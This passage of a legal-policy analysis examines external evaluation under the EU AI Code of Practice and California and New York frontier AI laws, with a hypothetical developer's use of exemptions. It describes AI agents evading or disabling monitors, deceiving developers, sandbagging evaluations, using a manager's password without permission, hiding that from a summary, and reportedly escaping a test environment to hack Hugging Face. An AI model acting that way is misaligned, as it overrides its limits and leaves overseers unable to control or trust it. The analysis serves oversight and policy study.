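The second exemption covers a developer that fails to appoint a qualified independent evaluator despite searching early. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must also promptly notify the evaluators it has identified. A developer that uses this exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

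A developer has clearly failed to find an evaluator if nobody qualified applies. The case is less clear if a suitable evaluator applies but then turns down the contract because of its terms on publication, or because it is busy until after the planned release. The clause doesn't require the developer to improve its offer or postpone the release, although a regulator could doubt that the search was serious. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators, so they would struggle to argue that they couldn't find one for biology or cyber-attacks. A new company could argue this more easily, as could any developer looking for an evaluator in a field with few specialists, such as manipulation of whole populations.

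### What evaluators get before release

Under Appendix 3.4, outside evaluators are owed the same kinds of support as the developer's own team. This includes access to the model's reasoning traces, the probabilities behind its answers, its internal activity, the version with the fewest safeguards (such as a helpful-only version), and gradients, which show how changes inside the model would alter its output. Evaluators should also get information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results. They should have enough computing power, as well as engineering help to find bugs and refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is.

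Much of this would count as grey-box or white-box access on the scale of Charnock and colleagues. But the phrase "as appropriate" qualifies the technical items, and the developer may weigh the danger of leaks and run background checks on people who could access the unreleased model's parameters (the numbers that make it up). A cautious company could argue that black-box access is enough for a given risk. The lobbying paper called for dropping the emphasis on deep access, but the drafters kept it in this qualified form.

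The code is more specific about time, giving "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, a fifth of that. But the 20-day figure is an example, and a developer could argue that an evaluator needs less time for tests it has used many times before.

### Access and publication after release

Measure 3.5 covers models already on the market. The developer must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning traces, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for selecting applicants. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here, but the one for a failed search does not, so a developer that found no evaluators before release must still give outside evaluators access afterwards.

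Evaluators can publish more freely at this stage. The developer must have a public procedure for reporting flaws, under which it cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in rare cases such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 contract terms required the company's written approval for publication.

The company also promises not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. For example, it may not sue them or cut off their accounts. To keep this protection, evaluators must follow the disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

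The rule on test data is looser after release than before it. The company may store and analyse the evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, and needs permission only to train a model on their inputs or outputs.

Appendix 3.5 contains neither the 30-day limit nor the promise of no retaliation. An evaluator who tests a model before release, when her findings could still change the release decision, therefore has to negotiate the right to publish.

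### What the regulator and the public learn

Developers must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. Measures 7.2 to 7.4 set out most of what the report must include about external evaluators. The developer must explain how it decided to release the model, and whether and how the evaluators' input informed that decision. It must also describe the access and resources the evaluators received, or arrange for them to give the AI Office this information directly. The developer chooses between these options, though direct reporting is better for honesty because evaluators can themselves disclose limits such as having had only four days.

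The developer also attaches any available reports by the evaluators, if confidentiality allows and the evaluators agree, but must not imply that it endorses those reports. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must show which exemption applied. The developer's own report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can form its own view.

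If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit its full report up to 15 business days after it was due, with an interim version in the meantime. The interim version covers the decision to release the model but need not explain why the company didn't use outside evaluators, so that explanation may arrive late.

Under Measure 10.2, companies publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive material. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment in general terms, but companies need not include an external evaluator's report or mention that there was none. They need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer.

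No evaluator can block a release. The developer uses its own criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and it has promised not to proceed if they aren't. A bad result from an outside evaluation is only one input to that decision.

### How a developer could use both exemptions

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has signed the safety chapter. Its model Alder went on sale in May 2025, two months before the code was published, and no one outside the company has tested it.

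In spring 2026 Larkfield prepares Birch, a cheaper version of Alder. Birch scores the same as Alder or slightly lower on benchmarks for all four listed risks. It has the same safeguards, and the staff can't think of any new way it could do harm. Alder qualifies as a reference model because of its age, because Larkfield built it, and because nobody has reason to think it unsafe. Birch therefore counts as similarly safe for all four risks, and Larkfield can release it relying on its own tests alone.

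Cedar, which Larkfield plans to release in the autumn, is an agent that works unattended for hours and is far better than Birch at finding flaws in software. Its scores on biological weapons and manipulation match Birch's, so Larkfield claims the first exemption again for those two risks, but it can't do so for cyber-attacks or loss of control. Three months before release, it opens a public call for evaluators, which runs for 20 business days, and two apply. One earns most of its income from Larkfield and so isn't independent. The other knows the subject but has no secure systems for handling an unreleased model. Larkfield appoints neither, adds to its safety margin, finds the risks still acceptable and releases Cedar.

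| Model and risk | Outside test required before release? | Free access for outsiders after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Birch, all four risks | No, it matches Alder | No |
| Cedar, weapons and manipulation | No, it matches Birch | No |
| Cedar, cyber-attacks and loss of control | No, the search failed | Yes |

A year later, Larkfield releases Dogwood, which performs like Cedar in every respect. Cedar has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has its report, so Cedar can now serve as the reference for cyber-attacks too, and Dogwood needs no outside test. Larkfield has now released four models without outside testing beforehand, and on a plain reading it has complied with the code each time.

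The AI Office could still intervene, either by finding that three months' notice was too short for a search to count as early or by using Article 92 to send in its own experts. Larkfield must also give outside evaluators access after release. If they found that Cedar could break into hospital networks, Cedar could no longer serve as a reference model, and Larkfield would have six months to find another or put Dogwood through the evaluation it had skipped.

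## Whether the EU code's duty covers alignment

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had found a qualified evaluator to test its agent Cedar for loss of control. The evaluator could run a capability evaluation, telling Cedar to copy itself to another server and recording how often it succeeds. Or she could run an alignment evaluation, giving Cedar ordinary work and watching whether it tries to escape supervision. Appendix 3.5, the clause that requires the outside test, doesn't specify which kind, so the answer depends on how a lawyer reads it together with several other parts of the code.

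### The case for including alignment

Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. In Appendix 1.4, Samwald and colleagues list "misalignment with human intent or values" as its first possible cause, and they also list deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. They describe the other three risks by what a model might enable, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the manipulation of a large population. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, and several of its listed causes are inclinations. An evaluator who tested only abilities would therefore leave out much of the risk as the drafters describe it.

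Appendix 1.3 divides the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group that covers the model's tools and surroundings. "Misalignment with human intent" is the first of the ten propensities. Another, "lawlessness", includes acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have. An agent that opened a locked folder with a manager's password would probably be showing lawlessness.

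Developers also need to know about their models' propensities to comply with other parts of the code. They must describe these propensities in the Model Report, update the report if the propensities change materially, and look for relevant differences before claiming that a new model is similarly safe. A developer that had never measured its model's propensities could hardly do any of this.

The glossary's definition of "deception" covers a model that notices it is being evaluated and underperforms. Appendix 3.2 requires outside evaluators, like the developer's own, to minimise the risk of this, so they have to think about alignment even in a capability test. But this gives only limited support to the view that the duty covers alignment. An evaluator may be able to overcome the underperformance by training the model further on the task, a method the appendix suggests. The evaluator would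 then have a more reliable capability score but still not know how readily the model would deceive anyone in ordinary use.

The phrase "at least state-of-the-art" in Measure 3.2 better supports the view that the duty covers alignment. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. If external tests for scheming, such as those on GPT-5, are now at the forefront of research on loss of control, a signatory that omits them has a weak claim to meet the standard. A developer could reply that the phrase governs how well a test is done and lets the developer choose which tests to run.

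Measure 3.2 also requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities or emergent properties. Its examples of evaluation methods include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault. Alignment researchers often use this method, but it is only an example, and a developer could direct the open-ended testing at capability limits alone.

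### The case against

Under Measure 3.2, evaluations assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". (Affordances are what the model's tools and setting allow it to do.) On an ordinary reading, "and/or" means any one of the four is enough. The same wording appears in Appendix 3.2 and in the measure on post-release monitoring, so it is unlikely to be a mistake.

Measure 4.1 more explicitly gives priority to capabilities. It requires developers to sort each risk into tiers and use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must define the tiers by capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities. A developer can use other criteria for a risk it has identified itself if tiers don't suit that risk, but it must use tiers for the four listed risks. Loss of control is one of these four, so Larkfield couldn't base its criteria for it on alignment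 alone, even if its staff thought that made more sense.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk supports the same conclusion, because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A badly aligned model with very limited capabilities poses no systemic risk under this definition. That is a good reason to test capability first, but it doesn't justify skipping alignment tests if the model turns out to be highly capable.

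From these provisions Larkfield could argue that an outside capability test of Cedar is enough:

1. Appendix 3.5 requires outsiders to evaluate Cedar with regard to loss of control.

2. Measure 3.2 allows an evaluation to assess capabilities without propensities.

3. Appendix 1.3 lists the abilities to evade human oversight and to self-replicate as sources of systemic risk, so a test of those abilities is a test for loss of control.

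4. The evaluator trained Cedar on the tasks to reduce the risk of sandbagging, as Appendix 3.2 requires.

5. Larkfield's tiers are capability tiers, as Measure 4.1 requires, so the outside result feeds directly into its decision.

Larkfield also has a more modest argument. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluations in addition to the developer's own, but doesn't require outsiders to repeat all of the developer's tests. Larkfield could agree that a proper assessment of loss of control includes alignment, test that part in-house, and give the outsider only the capability part. This is probably easier to defend, because Larkfield wouldn't have to dispute the importance of alignment.

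### Reading the code by its purpose

Recital (i) of the code contains a rule for such disputes. Signatories accept that every commitment should be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and that interpreting commitments this way is particularly important because AI is developing so fast.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, according to the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and its purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter meaning that a provision should be read so that it has a practical effect. Although Commitment 8 does not concern external testing, a regulator could use the same methods to interpret Appendix 3.5.

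The result depends on how Cedar performs. If the evaluator gives Cedar good tools, trains it for the task and orders it 50 times to get past its monitor, and it fails every time, its inclinations matter much less for now. Recital (a) accepts a less advanced method where that method can conclusively rule out the risk, and proportionality weighs against demanding more. Larkfield would still have to show that 50 failures are conclusive, which is hard when a larger budget might have produced a success.

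Now suppose Cedar succeeds 40 times out of 50. Measure 3.4 requires Larkfield to estimate the probability of harm as well as its severity, and the probability depends on both how often Cedar would try to evade its monitor and how often it succeeds when it tries. If customers give Cedar ten million tasks a month and it tries once in a million tasks, Larkfield should expect about eight successful evasions a month. If it tries once in a thousand tasks, Larkfield should expect about 8,000, even though Cedar's score on the capability test is the same.

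Larkfield therefore needs some other reason to call the risk acceptable. The more its decision depends on safeguards, the more thoroughly Appendix 3.3 requires the evaluations to examine them. Measure 5.1 counts training a model to behave more safely as a safeguard. If Larkfield's reason is that it has trained Cedar not to evade monitoring, someone has to check whether the training worked, and that check is an alignment evaluation even if Larkfield calls it something else. If Larkfield instead relies on better monitoring and on isolating Cedar from other systems, it can commission a safeguard evaluation. If these protections work, they reduce the risk regardless of what Cedar is inclined to do, so the code's purpose doesn't clearly require an alignment test in that case.

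The argument for dividing the work is harder to answer. *Effet utile* counts against a reading under which nobody has to test propensities, because the word "propensities" would then have very little effect in Measure 3.2. But the word does have a practical effect if Larkfield's own staff test them, so the reply has to rest on the reason for bringing in outsiders. In an alignment evaluation, the tester chooses the scenarios, decides how realistic to make them and judges what counts as misbehaviour, so a team that wants a good result has many ways to get one. An outside check is arguably more valuable there than in a test of whether a model can copy a file to a server.

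That reply is persuasive as policy, but the code's wording doesn't compel its conclusion. The code clearly requires a developer to examine alignment when its case for releasing a capable model depends on the model's good behaviour. Whether an outsider must do any of that work is open to argument. Under recital (i), the chapter should also be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance, so the office could settle the point without rewriting the code.

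### What signatories have done

Outsiders can learn little about how signatories interpret the duty, because the public sees at most a summary of what they send to the AI Office. The companies' published frameworks give some indication. According to METR's comparison, the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, all signatories of the code, did not list misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk in December 2025.

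This doesn't prove the four were in breach. A company can cover much of the same ground under a heading such as autonomy, and the framework it sends to the AI Office may contain more than the one it publishes online. But a signatory with a systemic-risk model needs capability tiers for loss of control somewhere in its framework. Google DeepMind's capability thresholds for misalignment fit Measure 4.1 well.

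Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work matches the code. OpenAI has gone further than Larkfield would by letting outsiders test for scheming and search for attempts to subvert control, but that doesn't mean it thinks the code requires this. Another signatory could cite the gap on misalignment in OpenAI's playbook as evidence that the field has no settled state of the art to meet.

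Several of the code's signatories have since endorsed outside testing for loss of control in general terms. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency announced a joint text with seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the text supports independent assessments and says that evaluations should include both malicious use and loss of control. The announcement set no timetable and no penalties, and the text is separate from the code. Still, a company that signed both would find it awkward to argue in Brussels that outsiders shouldn't test for loss of control. It could more easily argue that they should test only capabilities, because the announcement doesn't mention alignment.

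### Guidance from the AI Office

When the code came out, its drafting chairs asked the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they also called for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for a safety unit of 100 people. They warned that the office's staff were excellent but too few, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

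Much of the detailed discussion takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. Its third meeting covered capability forecasts and harmful manipulation, another of the four listed risks, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

At the fourth Signatory Taskforce meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how developers could analyse the use of their models after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that information on how models behave in real applications can complement tests before release. Customers' usage logs would help an alignment evaluator, but the developer holds them, and Measure 3.5 doesn't mention them among the things outside evaluators may see.

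The same meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer accept more risk because comparable models are already available. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office would allow these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. A developer would therefore struggle to use a competitor's model to justify one that might escape control.

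Two days before that meeting, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report in October 2026, says the system scores qualifications and independence, including financial and management independence. The office calls these its current views and may change them.

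The scoring determines who may evaluate a model, but it could also affect what they test. Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to have significant expertise in the particular risk. If the AI Office decided that expertise in loss of control must include experience with alignment evaluations, a computer security specialist would no longer qualify on their own. The developer would then have an evaluator who is likely to ask for more than a capability test.

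The Commission also describes involving external evaluators as a key element in managing systemic risk, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act. This goes further than the article, which doesn't mention external evaluators. If the AI Office takes that view in enforcement, a developer that hasn't signed the code will find it harder to justify doing all its testing itself.

In November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks which systemic risks suit this method best, how long evaluators should stay and on what grounds a company might delay their findings. Loss of control is an obvious candidate, because the evaluators could study records of the models' real work. The workshop is also meant to gather expert opinion on the state of the art, which is the minimum standard for evaluations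 under Measure 3.2.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission listed loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, and did not limit this to the code's signatories. Meta, which declined to sign, must therefore also address the risk if it offers such a model in the EU, though it has more freedom in how it does so.

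The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August and adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including "independent external model evaluations" and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

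Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 firms, some of them Chinese, while Mondaq gives that figure only for the requests about training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

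Under Article 91 of the Act, each of these requests must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. The maximum fine for inadequate safety measures is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch.

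Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models made unplanned attacks on other companies during tests. According to cash.ch, the AI Office has been checking since August whether developers control large models well enough, and whether the models carry out cyber-attacks on their own initiative, which depends on their inclination as well as their ability.

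The scope of outside evaluation could depend on which risk such an incident falls under. The code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling attacks, so a developer could assess it by testing how much the model helps a hacker. A model that attacks a company without instructions fits better under loss of control. But the code also treats a model's theft of its own parameters as a cybersecurity breach for reporting purposes, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the risks at present lie mainly in cybersecurity. If a developer files an unprompted attack under cyber offence alone, its outside evaluators may measure how well the model hacks without examining why it attacked.

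Virkkunen maintains that the EU has the tools to deal with systems that escape control. Arab48 reports that she pointed to a scientific panel of 60 experts and to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for it. Mätzler says the AI Office has also set up complaint and whistleblower channels and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. As far as public reports show, by early December 2026 the office had not found a breach, imposed a fine, or ruled on whether an outside capability test is enough for loss of control.

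## State transparency laws in California and New York

In August 2024, almost a year before the European Commission published its code, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required outside audits. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, ten times the EU's threshold. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure.

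From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check that it was meeting these duties. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents, assessed the company's internal controls, listed any breaches and signed a report. The developer would have published a redacted copy and shown the state's attorney general the full version on request.

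This was a demanding compliance audit. Developers' duties included not releasing an unreasonably risky model, so an auditor could hardly have signed the report without forming a view of the risk. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, but the audit clause didn't require the auditor to repeat them or to run the model at all.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked a group of experts to work out a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group.

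### What the governor's experts said about outsiders

The experts published their final report in June 2025. They strongly favoured transparency but argued that it isn't enough, because its value is "naturally limited by the information these developers have", and companies can't disclose dangers they haven't noticed. They therefore called third-party risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this passage at length.

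They gave three reasons for preferring third parties. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs. These people also come from more varied backgrounds than developers' staff, so they notice different things. And society needs assessments from people without "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developers.

The argument from numbers is a stronger case for letting many researchers examine a released model than for hiring one firm to examine an unreleased one. The argument from independence fits SB 1047's kind of audit poorly, because the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor. The experts called testers hired by a developer "second-party contractors" and reserved "third-party" for people with no such ties, while legislators have mostly used "third-party" for anyone outside the company.

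The experts also thought verification could help developers. A company that could prove it follows best practice might face less liability, and competitors would have a reason to match it. But people who commented on the draft in March 2025 warned that the field was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models.

### How SB 53 lost its audit

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report as the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53. In July 2025 he agreed to the committee's request for an annual audit of each large developer's compliance with its own safety protocol. The audits would start in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. In response to the shortage of auditors, the committee argued that governments can help create markets that serve the public, and that waiting for a catastrophe before requiring checks would reward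 bad actors.

Legislators removed the audit requirement over the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, from September and also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and several other trade bodies opposed it unless amended. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The table compares the July version, including the committee's amendments, with the law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

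| Subject | July 2025 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| What the developer publishes about outside assessments of a new model | Their results, how much access the assessors had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | A summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved |
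| Reporting dangers to the attorney general | Developers could not use contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk | Only developers' employees have protection |
| Assessments of risk from the developer's own use of its models | Published | Summarised for a state office in confidence |

The July version would have required OpenAI to disclose how little time SecureBio had with Astra, but the signed law requires it to report only that SecureBio was involved. The signed law also lacks the earlier protection for outside firms, which matters because evaluators usually work under confidentiality terms written by the developer.

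### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but does not have to disclose anything about outside evaluators.

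A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its protections. When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

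Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, is large enough to fall under these rules. It could write in its framework that its own staff assess all catastrophic risks and that it doesn't use third parties. It would then state in its transparency report for Cedar that no third-party evaluators took part. If both statements are true, Larkfield has met the two requirements.

An attorney general would have only a weak argument that a company must use third parties in order to describe its approach to "using third parties", even though SB 53 tells courts to interpret it liberally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members before the final vote that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Law firms' guidance also treats third-party evaluation as optional. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds "(if any)" after "third-party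 evaluators", and ZwillGen tells developers to disclose "whether" such evaluators were involved. A court would also see that the legislature had considered an audit requirement and removed it.

California's SB 53 doesn't define "third-party evaluator." A consultant who earns all her income from the developer she evaluates could count as one, though the EU code would disqualify her. SB 53 also sets no minimum for the access or time evaluators get. It does help them in one small way, because giving them a model to test doesn't count as deploying it and so doesn't require the developer to publish a report.

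SB 53 makes voluntary promises like those made in Seoul enforceable for as long as a company keeps them in its framework. If a company's framework commits it to outside testing of every new model and it skips one, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The same maximum applies if the company makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the company can delete the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and a cautious lawyer might advise it never to make one.

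California requires a large developer that used no outside evaluator to say so on its website. A signatory of the EU code in the same position has to tell the AI Office why, but doesn't have to tell anyone else.

### Alignment in the definitions

The legislature clearly had misbehaving models in mind. Its findings name loss of control beside hacking and biological attacks, and "catastrophic risk" covers more than misuse. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

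- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyber-attack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

A large developer's framework must therefore deal with a model that evades control and cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". But the framework's thresholds, similar to the capability tiers in the EU code, concern whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Larkfield could set a threshold for Cedar's ability to escape supervision and test that ability in-house without ever measuring how often Cedar tries to escape.

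SB 53 comes closest to addressing alignment in its list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The list includes cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but only if the deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

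Excluding evaluations makes sense, because a duty to report every bad result would discourage companies from looking for them. But the exclusion also means that Larkfield wouldn't have to file an incident report if Cedar disabled its monitor in 40 of an alignment evaluator's 50 test runs. Larkfield's summary of its risk assessments might include the results, if the company made the test part of those assessments. If Cedar did the same thing once during real work at Larkfield, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to tell the state.

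The wording leaves out deception of customers. If an invoice-checking agent used a manager's password and omitted this from its summary, it would have deceived its user, not its developer, and the harm would also be far too small to qualify. "Loss of control" counts as a separate kind of incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2025, the definition also included property damage. If a model broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, its developer might therefore not have to report the incident unless the model had also deceived the developer.

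### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was also scaled back. As introduced in March 2025, it would have required frontier developers to hire third-party auditors to verify their compliance and to send annual reports to the state's attorney general. Legislators removed these requirements before passing the bill in June. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) attributes the change to concerns about what audits would cost developers and how well they would work. California's experts published their case for outside assessment within days of the vote.

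The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection apparently didn't know about the change when it wrote its analysis a month later, in July. It cited an earlier print of New York's RAISE Act, called the bill's audits "arguably the most significant difference" from SB 53, and used them to support an audit in California.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

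The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. A large developer in New York will therefore have to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved, and it can comply by disclosing that none were. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control, but neither state requires anyone to test for this.

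MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final act omits the audit requirement but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, gets broad power to make and enforce rules. It might use that power to ask for more detail about outside evaluators, though the limits of its power are not yet clear.

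The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on 29 July and referred to committee, would restore an audit requirement by making large developers hire a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would report on whether the company followed its own framework, where that framework needed more clarity or detail, whether the company's redactions were justified, and whether its statements to the public and the government about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. The verifier would have access to unredacted documents and would publish a summary of the report within 60 days.

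The independence rules in A. 11636 are more precise than SB 1047's. The developer couldn't make payment depend on the result, and neither side could hold a financial stake in the other. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do the work, and accreditation would require both technical expertise in model safety and experience of corporate compliance. But the verifier would check documents and conduct against a framework the company wrote. If the framework contained no alignment test, the verifier could call the framework unclear but couldn't demand the test. Illinois has gone further than either state by enacting an annual audit requirement.

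California still had no independent audit requirement in July 2026, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on standards for AI auditors. The committee also described a change in Anthropic's position. In 2024, the company expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought it was too early to fix the standards. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it was "time to go beyond transparency" and proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

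### Disclosures since January 2026

There appears to be no public count of what large developers have disclosed about third-party evaluators under SB 53 since it took effect, and the law doesn't require anyone to compile one. Companies post transparency reports on their own websites and don't have to send them to the state. They can also put the information in a system card, the long technical document that usually accompanies a new model. A reader then has to find the relevant passages in each card and judge whether an evaluator described as "involved" tested the model for an afternoon or a month.

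Incidents are even harder to follow because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are summaries of risk from internal use. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual overview, but it will combine the companies' reports and leave out their names.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its development and testing of advanced models. The case centres on a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the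 public* (2026). The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that his office counts the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Many of the allegations concern alignment. The complaint accuses OpenAI of training models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Both descriptions resemble SB 53's definition of a reportable deception.

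Yet the legal grounds for the suit reported in the press are older and more general than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by putting people and infrastructure at risk, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict controls it didn't have. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation.

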